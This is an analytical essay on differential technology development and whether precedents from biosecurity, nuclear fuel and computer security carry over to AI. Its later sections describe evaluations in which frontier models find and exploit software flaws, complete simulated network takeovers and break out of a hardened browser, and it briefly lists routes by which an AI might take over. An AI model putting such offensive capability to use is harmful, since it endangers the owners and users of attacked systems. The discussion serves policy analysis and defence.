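# Differential development and AI: where the precedents from biosecurity and computer security fail to fit

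## Differential development and the precedents cited for it

Differential development means changing the relative timing of technologies so that those that reduce a risk arrive before those that raise it. A government practises it when it pays for vaccine research and restricts work on biological weapons. A software company practises it when it moves its programmers to a safer language before attackers find the flaws in its older code. Supporters cite successes in biosecurity, nuclear security and computer security, and propose the same approach for AI.

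The practice is much older than the name. In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg traces it to the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours, and taught threatened cities how to withstand a siege in the hope of making aggressive war impractical.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, as a policy for dangers that could end or cripple civilisation. He argued that a ban on a technology will almost certainly be broken if the technology promises large profits and needs neither rare materials nor big factories. Some violations may be tolerable when the ban covers chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single violation could be fatal when it covers machines that copy themselves in the wild. Bostrom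 thought people could still influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. He defined his policy as "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that lessen the hazards of other technologies.

His two worked examples were nanotechnology and biotechnology. For nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could acquire offensive capabilities, because a secret shared by many people is very hard to contain. For biotechnology, he wanted to promote vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible. He counted a development that helps offence and defence equally as neutral for security, but as a gain if it was made by a country "we identify as responsible".

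Bostrom also put superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, on his list of technologies to speed up. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that a superintelligence could shorten the gap between the first destructive nanomachines and the defences against them. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) suspects that few people would now put superintelligence on such a list. He wonders whether the list of approved technologies just follows whatever danger people are discussing at the time.

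Bostrom returned to the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and in a 2019 paper, where he singled out technologies that raise or lower existential risk. Another of his proposals, which Sandberg calls the technology completion conjecture, helps explain why the order of arrival matters so much to him. It holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If that is even roughly true, bans only delay technologies, and the only choice left is the order in which they arrive. Sandberg gives the example of vaccines, which could have been invented before long sea voyages began. The New World could then have escaped its great epidemics.

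The first attempt at a full academic account came from Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*. Their model was clean energy, where governments and firms pushed low-emission technologies forward in order to limit climate change. They asked what a whole portfolio of technologies does to one particular risk, and which members of the portfolio somebody could usefully hurry or hold back. In a summary of the paper, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues sort the relevant technologies into four categories:

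- Risk-increasing technologies do slow, insidious harm or could cause a catastrophe. A coal-fired power station does the slow kind.
- Safety technologies lower a risk by modifying the risky technology itself, as carbon-capture equipment does when engineers fit it to that power station.
- Defensive technologies lower the risk from another technology without altering it. Sandberg's example is the seat belt.
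- Substitute technologies deliver much the same benefit with less risk, as solar panels do in place of coal.

The categories overlap a little. Sandberg classes the seat belt as defence because it leaves the car's basic technology unchanged, but a seat belt is also part of the car, so one could fairly call it a safety technology. A vaccine is a clearer case of defence because it changes the patient, not the virus.

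Sandbrink and colleagues wrote that the approach requires people in practice to be able to anticipate or identify what a technology will do and to shift its timing. They found that both are sometimes possible. They did not expect the approach to replace other ways of thinking about how to govern innovation. The later journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, 2024), has the same aim and much the same categories but drops the word "differential" altogether.

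Sorting technologies into these categories is harder than the list suggests, and Nielsen gives examples on which well-informed people disagree. Many analysts argued that Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, though apparently defensive, would make a country readier to strike first by protecting it from retaliation. A vaccine can help an attacker who immunises his own side before spreading the disease. Nielsen finds flame-retardant building materials and aircraft safety engineering easy to classify because their effect on risk is clear. He is less sure about new technologies with long, branching chains of consequences, and wants independent evaluators to reassess them regularly.

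### Defensive acceleration

Bostrom's definition calls for slowing harmful technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, and later writers differ on which part they emphasize. Nielsen thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too readily, and compares them to front-door locks, which most people want even though they won't stop a determined burglar. Sandberg prefers speeding up beneficial technologies, partly because people get excited about new funding for a research field but fight cuts to one.

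Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, leaned furthest towards acceleration. In late November 2023 he published an essay called "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a similarly titled manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but wanted to be more selective about which technologies to accelerate. He called his position "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" stands for defensive, differential, decentralised and democratic. The defences he had in mind covered the physical world, biology, computers and information.

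A year later, in *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) gave two reasons for distrusting efforts to slow things down. He argued that delay forgoes benefits, because technology and growth have on balance done people a great deal of good, and that it is unstable, because whoever cheats most cleverly gets ahead. He allowed that restraint can work for a while and cited nuclear non-proliferation as an example.

Buterin's larger departure from Bostrom is his support for decentralisation. In 2002 Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting and defended pre-emptive force, as a last resort, against states that refuse to control a world-ending technology. Buterin wants defences that work without assuming the right people are in charge. He argues that when attack is easy, people end up either in constant conflict or ruled by whoever is strongest, and that a protector powerful enough to keep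 everyone safe can become the danger. As an example, he cites the World Health Organization's slowness to acknowledge that the Covid-19 virus spreads through the air.

The gap between the two positions has since narrowed. Buterin conceded that his first essay contained no specific strategy to "slow down the bad", only vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence. He took the objection seriously because some critics expected very powerful AI within a few years, too soon for defences alone to be ready. He therefore supported legal liability for the harm that AI does and, if that proved too weak, a mechanism built into industrial AI hardware that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. He regards both as stopgaps while defences catch up.

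### The precedents

A precedent here is an earlier case of differential development outside AI that people cite as a model for AI. Seven come up repeatedly. Five concern a technology or family of technologies, and the other two are ways of paying for protective work.

**Research reactor fuel.** Many small research reactors ran on highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in a bomb. In 1978 the US Department of Energy began a programme to develop fuels with less than 20 per cent uranium-235 and convert reactors to them, according to Argonne National Laboratory. In November 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which now runs the programme, announced that a reactor at Kyoto University was the 110th facility it had converted or confirmed as shut. A good part of that total is closures. Argonne had earlier counted more than 70 conversions and nearly 30 shutdowns.

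**Rapid vaccine platforms.** A vaccine platform is a manufacturing method that stays largely the same from one disease to the next, so developers need only swap in genetic instructions for the new pathogen. Universities, companies and public funders spent decades developing the messenger-RNA platform before Covid-19. Chinese scientists made the genome of the virus public in January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, less than eleven months later. In 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, set out to cut that interval to 100 days, and the G7 governments endorsed the goal.

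**Metagenomic and wastewater surveillance.** Public health agencies have tested sewage for poliovirus for decades, and in September 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention launched a national wastewater system to track Covid-19. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect a pathogen that nobody was looking for, and falling sequencing costs have made this plausible. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that sequencing one human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022.

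Memory-safe programming languages automatically prevent most of the errors that programmers make when they manage a computer's memory by hand, as they do in older languages such as C and C++. Attackers can use these errors to read or overwrite data. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, began sponsoring one memory-safe language, Rust, in 2009, and Rust's developers released the first stable version in 2015. After moving much of its new Android code to such languages, Google reported in 2024 that memory flaws had fallen from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent.

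**Public cryptography.** In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line, and academics and companies have built on it in public since. The US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s, but Sandberg judges that portable code and the growth of internet trade largely defeated its export controls. He regards newer work on encryption that can withstand a future quantum computer as one of the clear cases of differential development. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology opened its search for such methods in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024.

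**Payments for medical countermeasures.** A company that develops a treatment for smallpox or anthrax may never find a customer, so governments have offered to buy such treatments. In 2004 the US Congress passed the Project BioShield Act, which came with $5.6 billion over ten years to buy drugs and vaccines against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear agents. The government could commit to a purchase while a product was still in development, and it paid mainly on delivery.

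**US biodefence research after 2001.** In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, and five people died. Congress responded by rapidly expanding research into dangerous pathogens and the defences against them. Biodefence spending at the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, rose from roughly $50 million in 2001 to more than $1.5 billion within a few years. The expansion also created hazards, because more laboratories and more people were working with those pathogens.

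### Carrying the idea over to AI

Three AI terms recur in the debate. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with suitable computers can run and alter it. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend, and a misaligned system pursues other goals.

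People apply differential development to AI in two different ways. Sandberg applies it to the AI system itself. He argues that alignment research should run ahead of research that makes AI more capable, because the result could be disastrous if powerful AI arrives before anyone has a method of making it safe. Alignment is a safety technology under the four categories. Buterin focuses mostly on defensive technologies. He considers how an AI might take over the world and proposes a defence against each route. He would counter hacking with stronger computer security, an engineered plague with better biological defences, and mass persuasion with tools that help people judge what they read. These defences would also be useful against human attackers.

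Four features of AI affect how well the precedents apply to it. The same AI model can serve attack and defence, for example by finding software flaws for either side. AI can advance as quickly as software is developed, while the reactor programme has been going since 1978 and even the fastest vaccine took most of a year. A few firms control the most advanced AI and decide who gets a new capability first and with what safeguards. Finally, the AI system itself may be the threat, which was never possible with reactor fuel or a programming language.

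## What had to be true for the precedents to work

Whether those four features of AI matter depends on what the precedents relied on. Sandberg gives a full account of this, drawing on many cases, including solar power, nuclear weapons and Canada's ban on margarine from 1886 to 1949. He ends by listing conditions under which differential development has a fair chance of working.

### Sandberg's conditions

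Differential development requires someone to judge in advance what a technology will do, and people have a poor record of doing so. When the writer Havelock Ellis asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, Maxim answered that it would make war impossible. In the Soviet Union in the 1960s, Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, so he published it. American engineers translated his book and used it in designing the stealth bomber.

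Sandberg still thinks foresight is sometimes possible. Long before anyone built a nuclear weapon, people could tell it would be more destructive than a conventional one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical reactions. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves in small steps, or spreads slowly enough for people to watch what it does. Engineers made cars safer in this way, adding seat belts and crumple zones as they saw how people died in crashes.

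He thinks such judgements are most reliable when a protective technology works mainly through direct effects, and least reliable for general-purpose technologies, which are used throughout the economy and have unpredictable, usually mixed effects. AI is about as general-purpose as a technology can be, so the warning applies to it. Sandberg nevertheless calls the case for putting alignment research ahead of AI capability "very clear". The two positions are consistent if alignment research is much narrower than AI as a whole, with one purpose and few side effects, but that is an empirical claim that needs its own evidence.

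Sandberg also wants several independent evaluators because of the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one of many groups can take a step that affects everybody. Even if all the groups mean well and the step would be a mistake, the group that most overestimates the benefits will still go ahead. If each of twenty groups has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

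A protective technology needs only one willing funder, so it is more likely to be developed when many potential funders can act independently. Mozilla, for example, could sponsor Rust without first persuading the rest of the software industry. When a few firms control a technology, fewer actors make these decisions, so it is less likely that any of them will take a harmful step or fund a protective one.

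More money must also be able to speed up the work. The usual examples are the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, each of which probably brought its technology forward by a decade or more. Sandberg considers them bad models because both came out of arms races and consumed a noticeable part of a superpower's budget. He prefers the example of solar power, where the price of a panel has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings would reduce the price to about 11 per cent of its original level. The people who kept buying and funding solar power before it was competitive therefore made it cheaper for later buyers.

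Money has the most effect on technologies that few people have studied, and on simple ones that already have a working core. Sandberg adds that unglamorous work is often a good sign. He also warns that grants can't produce everything, and that the approach will meet opposition wherever one field's gain looks like another's loss.

His remaining conditions are that the protective technology acts directly on the risk, is cheap and acceptable enough to spread wherever people need it, and can be made safe. Permissive action links, which are coded locks on nuclear weapons, show that a sound device can still disappoint. The United States began introducing them in the 1960s to prevent unauthorised use. The locks were mandatory, but military officers resented them, and installation lagged for many years. Sandberg notes that the codes may even have been deliberately set to all zeros. He concludes that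 safety measures often do little when engineers add them late in a project.

### Three rules for technological fixes

Sandberg takes part of his account from three rules that Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University and Richard Nelson of Columbia University published in *Nature* in December 2008. Sarewitz and Nelson wanted to know why research solves some social problems quickly and barely touches others. According to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, they compared vaccination with the teaching of reading. Their rules are:

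- The technology must largely embody the cause-and-effect link between the problem and its solution.
- People must be able to assess its results by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria.
- Research should improve a standardised technical core that already exists.

Vaccination satisfies all three. The vaccine itself does nearly everything needed to prevent the disease, so it works even in a badly run health system. Its benefits are hard to dispute, which lets doctors, schools, insurers and regulators coordinate around it. Researchers have been improving the same basic product for more than two centuries. Teachers have no equivalent for reading. They have tried many methods, but none has prevailed for long, and Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence that teaching had become more effective even over a century. Sarewitz told ASU News that when a problem fails the rules, governments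 should treat research on it as exploration that may pay off only in the long term and has a significant chance of failing.

The rules are a rough guide, and exceptions are easy to find. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz argue in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* that satisfying the rules is neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. Alessandro Volta, for example, broke at least two of the three rules when he invented the electric battery, because he had no body of theory to guide him and no standard device to improve. The paper recommends using the rules to screen out poor options.

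Their own screening method has experts score a technology from 0 to 1 on each rule, then combines the scores so that a zero on any rule makes the overall score zero. Applied strictly, this method would have rejected Volta's battery. Such a screen is useful for spreading a limited budget across many projects, but a low score is weak evidence that a particular project will fail.

### Four tests for a precedent

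Sandberg's conditions and the three rules overlap a good deal. For the comparison with AI, four tests capture most of what matters in them.

Separability is the degree to which people can advance the protective technology without advancing the dangerous one. It covers Sandberg's requirements that the protective technology act directly on the risk and be safe itself, as well as his warning about general-purpose technologies. Poor separability leads to spillover, where part of a protective advance also helps attackers or speeds up dangerous capability.

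There also has to be enough time to put the protection in place before the harmful technology does most of its damage. Sandberg and his co-authors found in the 2022 working paper that differential development can still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology. Their example is clean energy, which arrived long after coal. But the damage from coal builds up over decades, and a late start is far worse when a technology can do most of its damage in a week.

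Someone must have enough money, authority or control over a bottleneck to change the order in which technologies arrive. According to Sandberg's survey of past bans, bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one body makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, and have a strong incentive to do so. Control over a well-chosen bottleneck can partly make up for such unfavourable conditions. In 2006, for example, the US Congress stopped American banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites. Determined gamblers could get round the law, but it kept an online gambling market aimed at Americans from growing.

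Finally, the threat should be external, meaning that it comes from outside the people and systems that provide the protection, and it should not respond to the defence. Sandberg does not list this condition, but the rule about cause and effect depends on it. A vaccine embodies the solution to a disease only while the disease stays much the same, which is why flu vaccines need updating almost every year.

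The table applies these tests to the seven precedents.

| Precedent | Separability | Enough time | Someone able to steer | External threat that does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reactor fuel | Pass. The new fuel takes the place of the fuel that is usable in a bomb. | Pass. Conversion has taken decades, but the danger does not grow at software speed. | Pass. A single US programme has led the work since 1978. | Mostly. Uranium cannot adapt, though a thief can look for it elsewhere. |
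| Rapid vaccine platforms | Varies. Messenger-RNA work carries few risks of misuse; some work on virus-based vaccines carries more. | Partial. Decades of preparation came first, and Covid-19 still spread for most of a year before Britain authorised a vaccine. | Pass. Public funders and companies could speed up development. | Partial. The virus comes from outside but evolves. |
| Metagenomic and wastewater surveillance | Pass. Reading the genes in a sample does not create a new pathogen. | Partial. The US wastewater system began months after Covid-19 arrived. | Pass. Public health agencies can fund and run it. | Mostly. Metagenomic sequencing can detect even unexpected pathogens. |
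| Memory-safe languages | Pass. A safer language gives an attacker very little. | Partial. Old code stays in use for years. | Pass inside one company; weaker across the whole industry. | Partial. Attackers turn to other kinds of flaw. |
| Public cryptography | Partial. The same encryption also protects criminals. | Pass for quantum-safe encryption, where work began well ahead of the threat. | Partial. Standards bodies can lead, but the US government could not hold encryption back. | Partial. Code-breakers keep looking for weaknesses. |
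| Payments for medical countermeasures | Varies with the research behind each product. | Pass if delivery comes before an attack. | Pass. The government can create the market. | Partial. An attacker can choose an agent that the stockpile does not cover. |
| US biodefence research after 2001 | Fail. The work requires the dangerous organisms and trains people to handle them. | Unclear. The large increase in money came after an attack. | Pass. Congress raised spending about thirtyfold within a few years. | Fail. Investigators blamed the 2001 letters on a biodefence researcher. |

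Only reactor fuel comes close to meeting every condition. The other precedents each fall short on at least one, so a single shortfall would not be enough to rule out differential development for AI. Memory flaws in Google's software fell steeply even though attackers were free to look for other kinds of flaws. Vaccine makers can also respond to a changing virus. The review article *Advances in Vaccines Against Infectious Diseases* lists adaptability to viral evolution among the strengths of the messenger-RNA platform. In both cases, defenders could cope with a threat that adapted because they could either block a large class of attacks at once or update the defence quickly.

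Biodefence research is a more serious failure. To test a drug against a dangerous germ, a laboratory has to keep the germ, and its staff may learn things that would help an attacker. Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, warned that some research on countermeasures and pandemic preparedness could itself raise the risk of an accident or a deliberate attack. They stressed that only a small fraction of the work on Covid-19 carried such risks. But they also cited an index which found that only 1 per cent of countries had adequate review of research on especially dangerous pathogens.

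Protection is also easier to separate from harm in some kinds of biodefence than in others, and funders can choose the safer methods. Musunuri and colleagues favour investing in messenger-RNA vaccines, which carry few risks of misuse. They also prefer monitoring people for new infections to collecting huge numbers of animal viruses and studying them in laboratories. Both choices keep much of the protection with much less spillover into harmful uses.

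The anthrax letters are relevant to whether the threat came from outside the defence programme. In 2008 the US Department of Justice named Bruce Ivins, a long-time anthrax researcher at the Army's infectious disease institute, as its sole suspect. Ivins died that year before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence against him. In 2010, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters*, the government closed the case and concluded that he alone was responsible. He had denied any involvement, and the San Mateo Daily Journal reported that his family and some of his friends still insisted he was innocent. If the official account is right, the attacker learned to handle anthrax inside the defence programme before Congress expanded it. The case therefore counts against biodefence laboratories in general but is weak evidence about the effect of the extra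 money.

### Why "defensive" is hard to judge

All four tests assume that people can tell which technology is protective. In the disputes Nielsen describes, each side tends to think its own answer is obvious.

One of Nielsen's disputed examples is a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. It looks offensive because it lets one country devastate another, but there is a comparably strong argument that it is defensive, because its purpose is to deter anyone from using nuclear weapons at all. Nielsen thinks the answer may depend on the country's institutions, its doctrine on the use of force, its relations with other states, and how easily it could use the same weapons to strike first, none of which can be determined by examining the missile.

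Many people regard geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, as a possible defence against global warming. In his 2019 paper, Bostrom advised against developing forms of it that would let individuals drastically alter the climate on their own. The climate scientist Alan Robock has identified other risks, including disruption of the Indian monsoon and the food supply that depends on it. People disagree partly about side effects and partly about who would control the technology, so better engineering would settle only some of the disagreement.

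Even a technology that everyone agrees is defensive may protect the wrong thing. *Beyond Defensive Technology* describes defensive technologies as those that make the status quo harder to change, which is good only if the status quo deserves protection. Its example is resistance to jailbreaks, inputs that trick an AI model into ignoring its restrictions. Developers try to build this resistance into their models, but a dictator who used AI models to watch his subjects would want it too, because it would stop the subjects from using the models for their own ends. The essay still argues that most defensive technologies are good on balance, because people agree on many things worth preserving.

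### Why there is no single offence-defence balance

Scholars of war have argued about offence and defence for nearly fifty years. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) asks whether there is a meaningful balance between them at all. A 2026 essay from The Course Correct applies this literature to AI and biotechnology, and argues that supporters of defensive acceleration are wrong to speak of "the" offence-defence balance because every conflict has its own.

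The essay defines the offence-defence balance as the attacker's cost divided by the defender's cost of stopping that attack, so a ratio above one favours defence. The ratio depends on the attacker's goal as well as on the technology. In the essay's example, Countryland lies on an open plain and Nationplace lies in the mountains. To take half of Nationplace's territory, Countryland must spend three times what Nationplace spends on defence, a ratio of 3:1. If Countryland wants all the territory, the ratio might drop to 1:1, because Nationplace's small population would have to defend too large an area.

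Now suppose that Nationplace attacks instead. It has put all its military effort into attack, and the plain is exposed, so Countryland must spend six times as much on defence as Nationplace spends on attacking. That ratio is 1:6. The author combines the two by multiplying them, a method that comes from a 1998 article by Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann:

3/1 × 1/6 = 3/6 = 1/2

The combined balance is 1:2, which favours attack, even though Countryland would be attacking at a disadvantage. For each unit Nationplace spends, Countryland would have to spend 3 to attack or 6 to defend, so attacking costs it half as much as defending. Nationplace has an advantage in both roles, but its advantage is sixfold in attack and only threefold in defence. Each country therefore has a reason to strike first.

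Countryland could respond by building walls along its borders. If the walls raise the ratio against Nationplace's attack from 1:6 to 1:1, the combined balance becomes 3/1 × 1/1, or 3:1, and both countries are better off defending.

A third country, Stateground, has secretly stockpiled a contagious biological weapon. It has never used the weapon for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people, but the walls now remove that fear. In the example, the balance between Countryland and Stateground falls to 1:50. The geometric mean of this balance and the 3:1 balance with Nationplace is √(0.02 × 3), about 0.24, or roughly 1:4. Countryland has improved its position against Nationplace but made the region as a whole more favourable to attack.

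Invented numbers can show that such a reversal is possible, but not how often it happens. The author concedes that nobody has settled how to average different conflicts, and that the problem might disappear if Countryland allied with Stateground or if the walls let people through. The argument is strongest for rival states that might each attack first. It applies much less to a lone terrorist with a biological weapon, because everyone knows who is attacking and who is defending, so one ratio is enough. The author accepts this and thinks some defensive acceleration is very promising, especially in biotechnology. A vaccine can therefore be a sound defence against terrorism even if its effect on a conflict between two governments is uncertain.

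### What a difference between AI and biology proves

Critics often object to a precedent by listing ways AI differs from it. David Manheim does this in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, where he calls the differences "much more compelling" than the similarities. He argues that AI can do damage through far more routes than a pathogen can. He also notes that biology has an international ban on biological weapons, rules for laboratory safety and known bodies that receive reports of disease. When Manheim wrote, AI had no comparable system, and nobody was sure which incidents developers should report or to whom. These institutional differences can shrink as governments pass laws, so they reflect the state of regulation at the time more than the technology.

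A commenter named Steve objected that Manheim seemed to be adding up the similarities and subtracting the differences to get an overall score for the comparison. Steve thought no such score could exist, because how alike two things are depends on the topic. His example was himself and Manheim, who are extremely similar in a discussion of how the heart works but may have little in common in a discussion of films. By the same reasoning, a difference between biology and AI weakens an argument only if the argument relies on the two being alike in that respect.

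Manheim replied that careful reasoners may keep the similarities and differences separate, but that in practice people were making sloppy comparisons and misleading the public. He accepted limited comparisons, such as that Covid-19 showed the need to act early against a threat that grows exponentially, but strongly opposed general claims, such as that AI needs the same regulation as pathogens. His post had already conceded that differences alone are not a reason to reject similar strategies, and he asked whether a softer title would meet the objection. Steve thought the two titles Manheim suggested were improvements but also objected to the post's main claim. By the end they disagreed little about logic. Manheim was mostly worried about how people use the comparison, and he may well be right about that.

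Steve's test is the better way to judge a precedent, because anybody can find differences between two technologies. It takes more work to identify which of the four conditions an argument needs and then check whether AI meets it. For example, some argue that governments should commit money in advance to buy defences against AI attacks, as the United States did for smallpox and anthrax treatments. This argument depends on the threat staying the same until the defence arrives, and not on whether the defence is a drug or software. Smallpox will be the same disease when the treatment arrives, so an official can specify the product years ahead. An official who ordered a defence against AI-written malware on the same schedule would have to guess what the malware could do by the delivery date.

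## One AI model can serve both attack and defence

Reactor fuel passes the test of separability because the safer fuel is physically different from the dangerous one. Its uranium is less enriched, and engineers compensate by packing more uranium into the fuel. A thief would still have to enrich it before making a bomb, and better ways of packing uranium are little use to a bomb-maker. AI models have no equivalent of lower enrichment. A model that can find a flaw in a program for an owner who wants to fix it can also find it for someone who wants to break in.

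### Finding, fixing and exploiting a flaw

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model with unusual skill in computer security. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe using it to look for vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can use. They put a program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet and gave the model a request that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program". The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with steps for reproducing the flaw.

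One flaw it found this way had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash OpenBSD machines over a network, and OpenBSD's developers have since fixed it. A developer needs to know where such a flaw is and what triggers it in order to fix it, and an attacker needs the same information to exploit it.

A defender then has to correct the program without breaking anything else and get the correction to users. An attacker who wants more than a crash has to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the owner never allowed, such as taking control of the machine. Both jobs depend on understanding in detail how a program behaves and on trying things until one works. Developers train models to do this because customers want help with ordinary programming. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic did not explicitly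 train Mythos Preview to attack software. Its skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, which also made it better at repairs.

The balance between the two skills can still change from one model to the next. A month earlier, Anthropic had said that another of its models, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. When the researchers had Opus 4.6 try to write exploits for flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits as one of the main reasons Anthropic gave the model to a limited group instead of releasing it to everybody.

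Carlini and colleagues nevertheless expect defenders to gain more in the end. They compare language models with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws, as people had feared, but they are now a standard part of defence. The comparison works well for finding flaws but less well for building exploits, because a fuzzer stops at the crash and leaves the rest to a human expert. By contrast, Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview one evening to find a way to run their own code on somebody else's machine, and had a complete working exploit the next morning.

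Corsi, Kilian and Mallah are less hopeful in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They regard AI itself as largely neutral between attack and defence, but think attackers often have an advantage because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting a whole system. They add that the same AI system can favour attack in one field and defence in another. Their view and the fuzzer comparison are compatible if attackers gain first and defenders later. Carlini and colleagues think attackers could benefit more in the short term if developers release models carelessly, but hope that in the long term programmers will use the models to remove flaws before they ship new code.

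### How spillover reduces a lead

Some simple arithmetic shows why this matters for differential development. Suppose a research effort gives defenders a capability x months earlier than they would otherwise have had it. Some of the work also helps attackers, who get their capability s × x months earlier, where s stands for the spillover. The defenders' lead then grows by

x − sx = (1 − s)x

If x is 6 months and s is 0.9, the lead grows by 0.6 months, or about 18 days. If the attackers' access is also delayed by 4 months, the lead grows by 4.6 months. The table repeats the calculation for other values of s. All the numbers are assumptions chosen for illustration.

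| Spillover (s) | Change in lead from 6 months' progress | Change in lead with a 4-month delay for attackers as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +5.4 months | +9.4 months |
| 0.5 | +3.0 months | +7.0 months |
| 0.9 | +0.6 months | +4.6 months |
| 1.0 | none | +4.0 months |
| 1.2 | −1.2 months | +2.8 months |

When spillover is low, research is an efficient way to gain time. At s = 0.1, a funder could add four months to the lead by bringing defence forward about four and a half months. At s = 0.9, the same gain would require bringing it forward 40 months, so controlling access is likely to be cheaper.

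When s exceeds 1, the effort brings attack forward more than defence, and spending more makes the problem worse. This could happen if a better model finds flaws quickly but defenders have too few people to fix them. Attackers could then use the flaws at once, while protection would arrive only slightly sooner. A delay longer than (s − 1)x, which is 1.2 months in the table's last row, can still make the effort helpful overall.

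The table leaves out delays to ordinary defenders. If the restrictions meant for attackers also hold these defenders back by a month, the gain falls from 4.6 months to 3.6.

Nobody has measured s for a frontier model, and a single value could not describe AI as a whole. A tool that only translates old code into a memory-safe language would probably have a low s, while a model that is better at programming in general would have a much higher one. In the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, s seems to have exceeded 1, because repair had been well ahead and exploitation then improved hugely. But the Firefox experiment counted exploits and did not measure repairs in the same way, so it can't show whether s exceeded 1.

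### What testers found in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

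A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. With only ten attempts each, much of the difference between 6 and 3 could be luck. It matters more that models from two companies could complete the attack at all.

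AISI's task was easier than a real attack because the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off a security alert carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had network access. AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

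OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, rates its own models for cyber risk and first treated one as "High" in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for a forthcoming model called Astra. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), about seven months after the first High rating.

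A model counts as Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI based its decision partly on tests by experts, in which Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. In another test, which used 20 recently disclosed flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome, Astra found and used two more that were previously unknown. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release on 3 September, with stronger protections against harmful use.

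The ratings are a company's judgements against its own thresholds, so the step from High to Critical doesn't measure a particular increase in danger. They also cover only attack. To estimate s, testers would need comparable results for defence, such as how much sooner a hospital's network became hard to break into. AISI has started to look at defensive use. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI engineers used frontier models to search their own research platform for insecure settings.

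### Language models and design tools in biology

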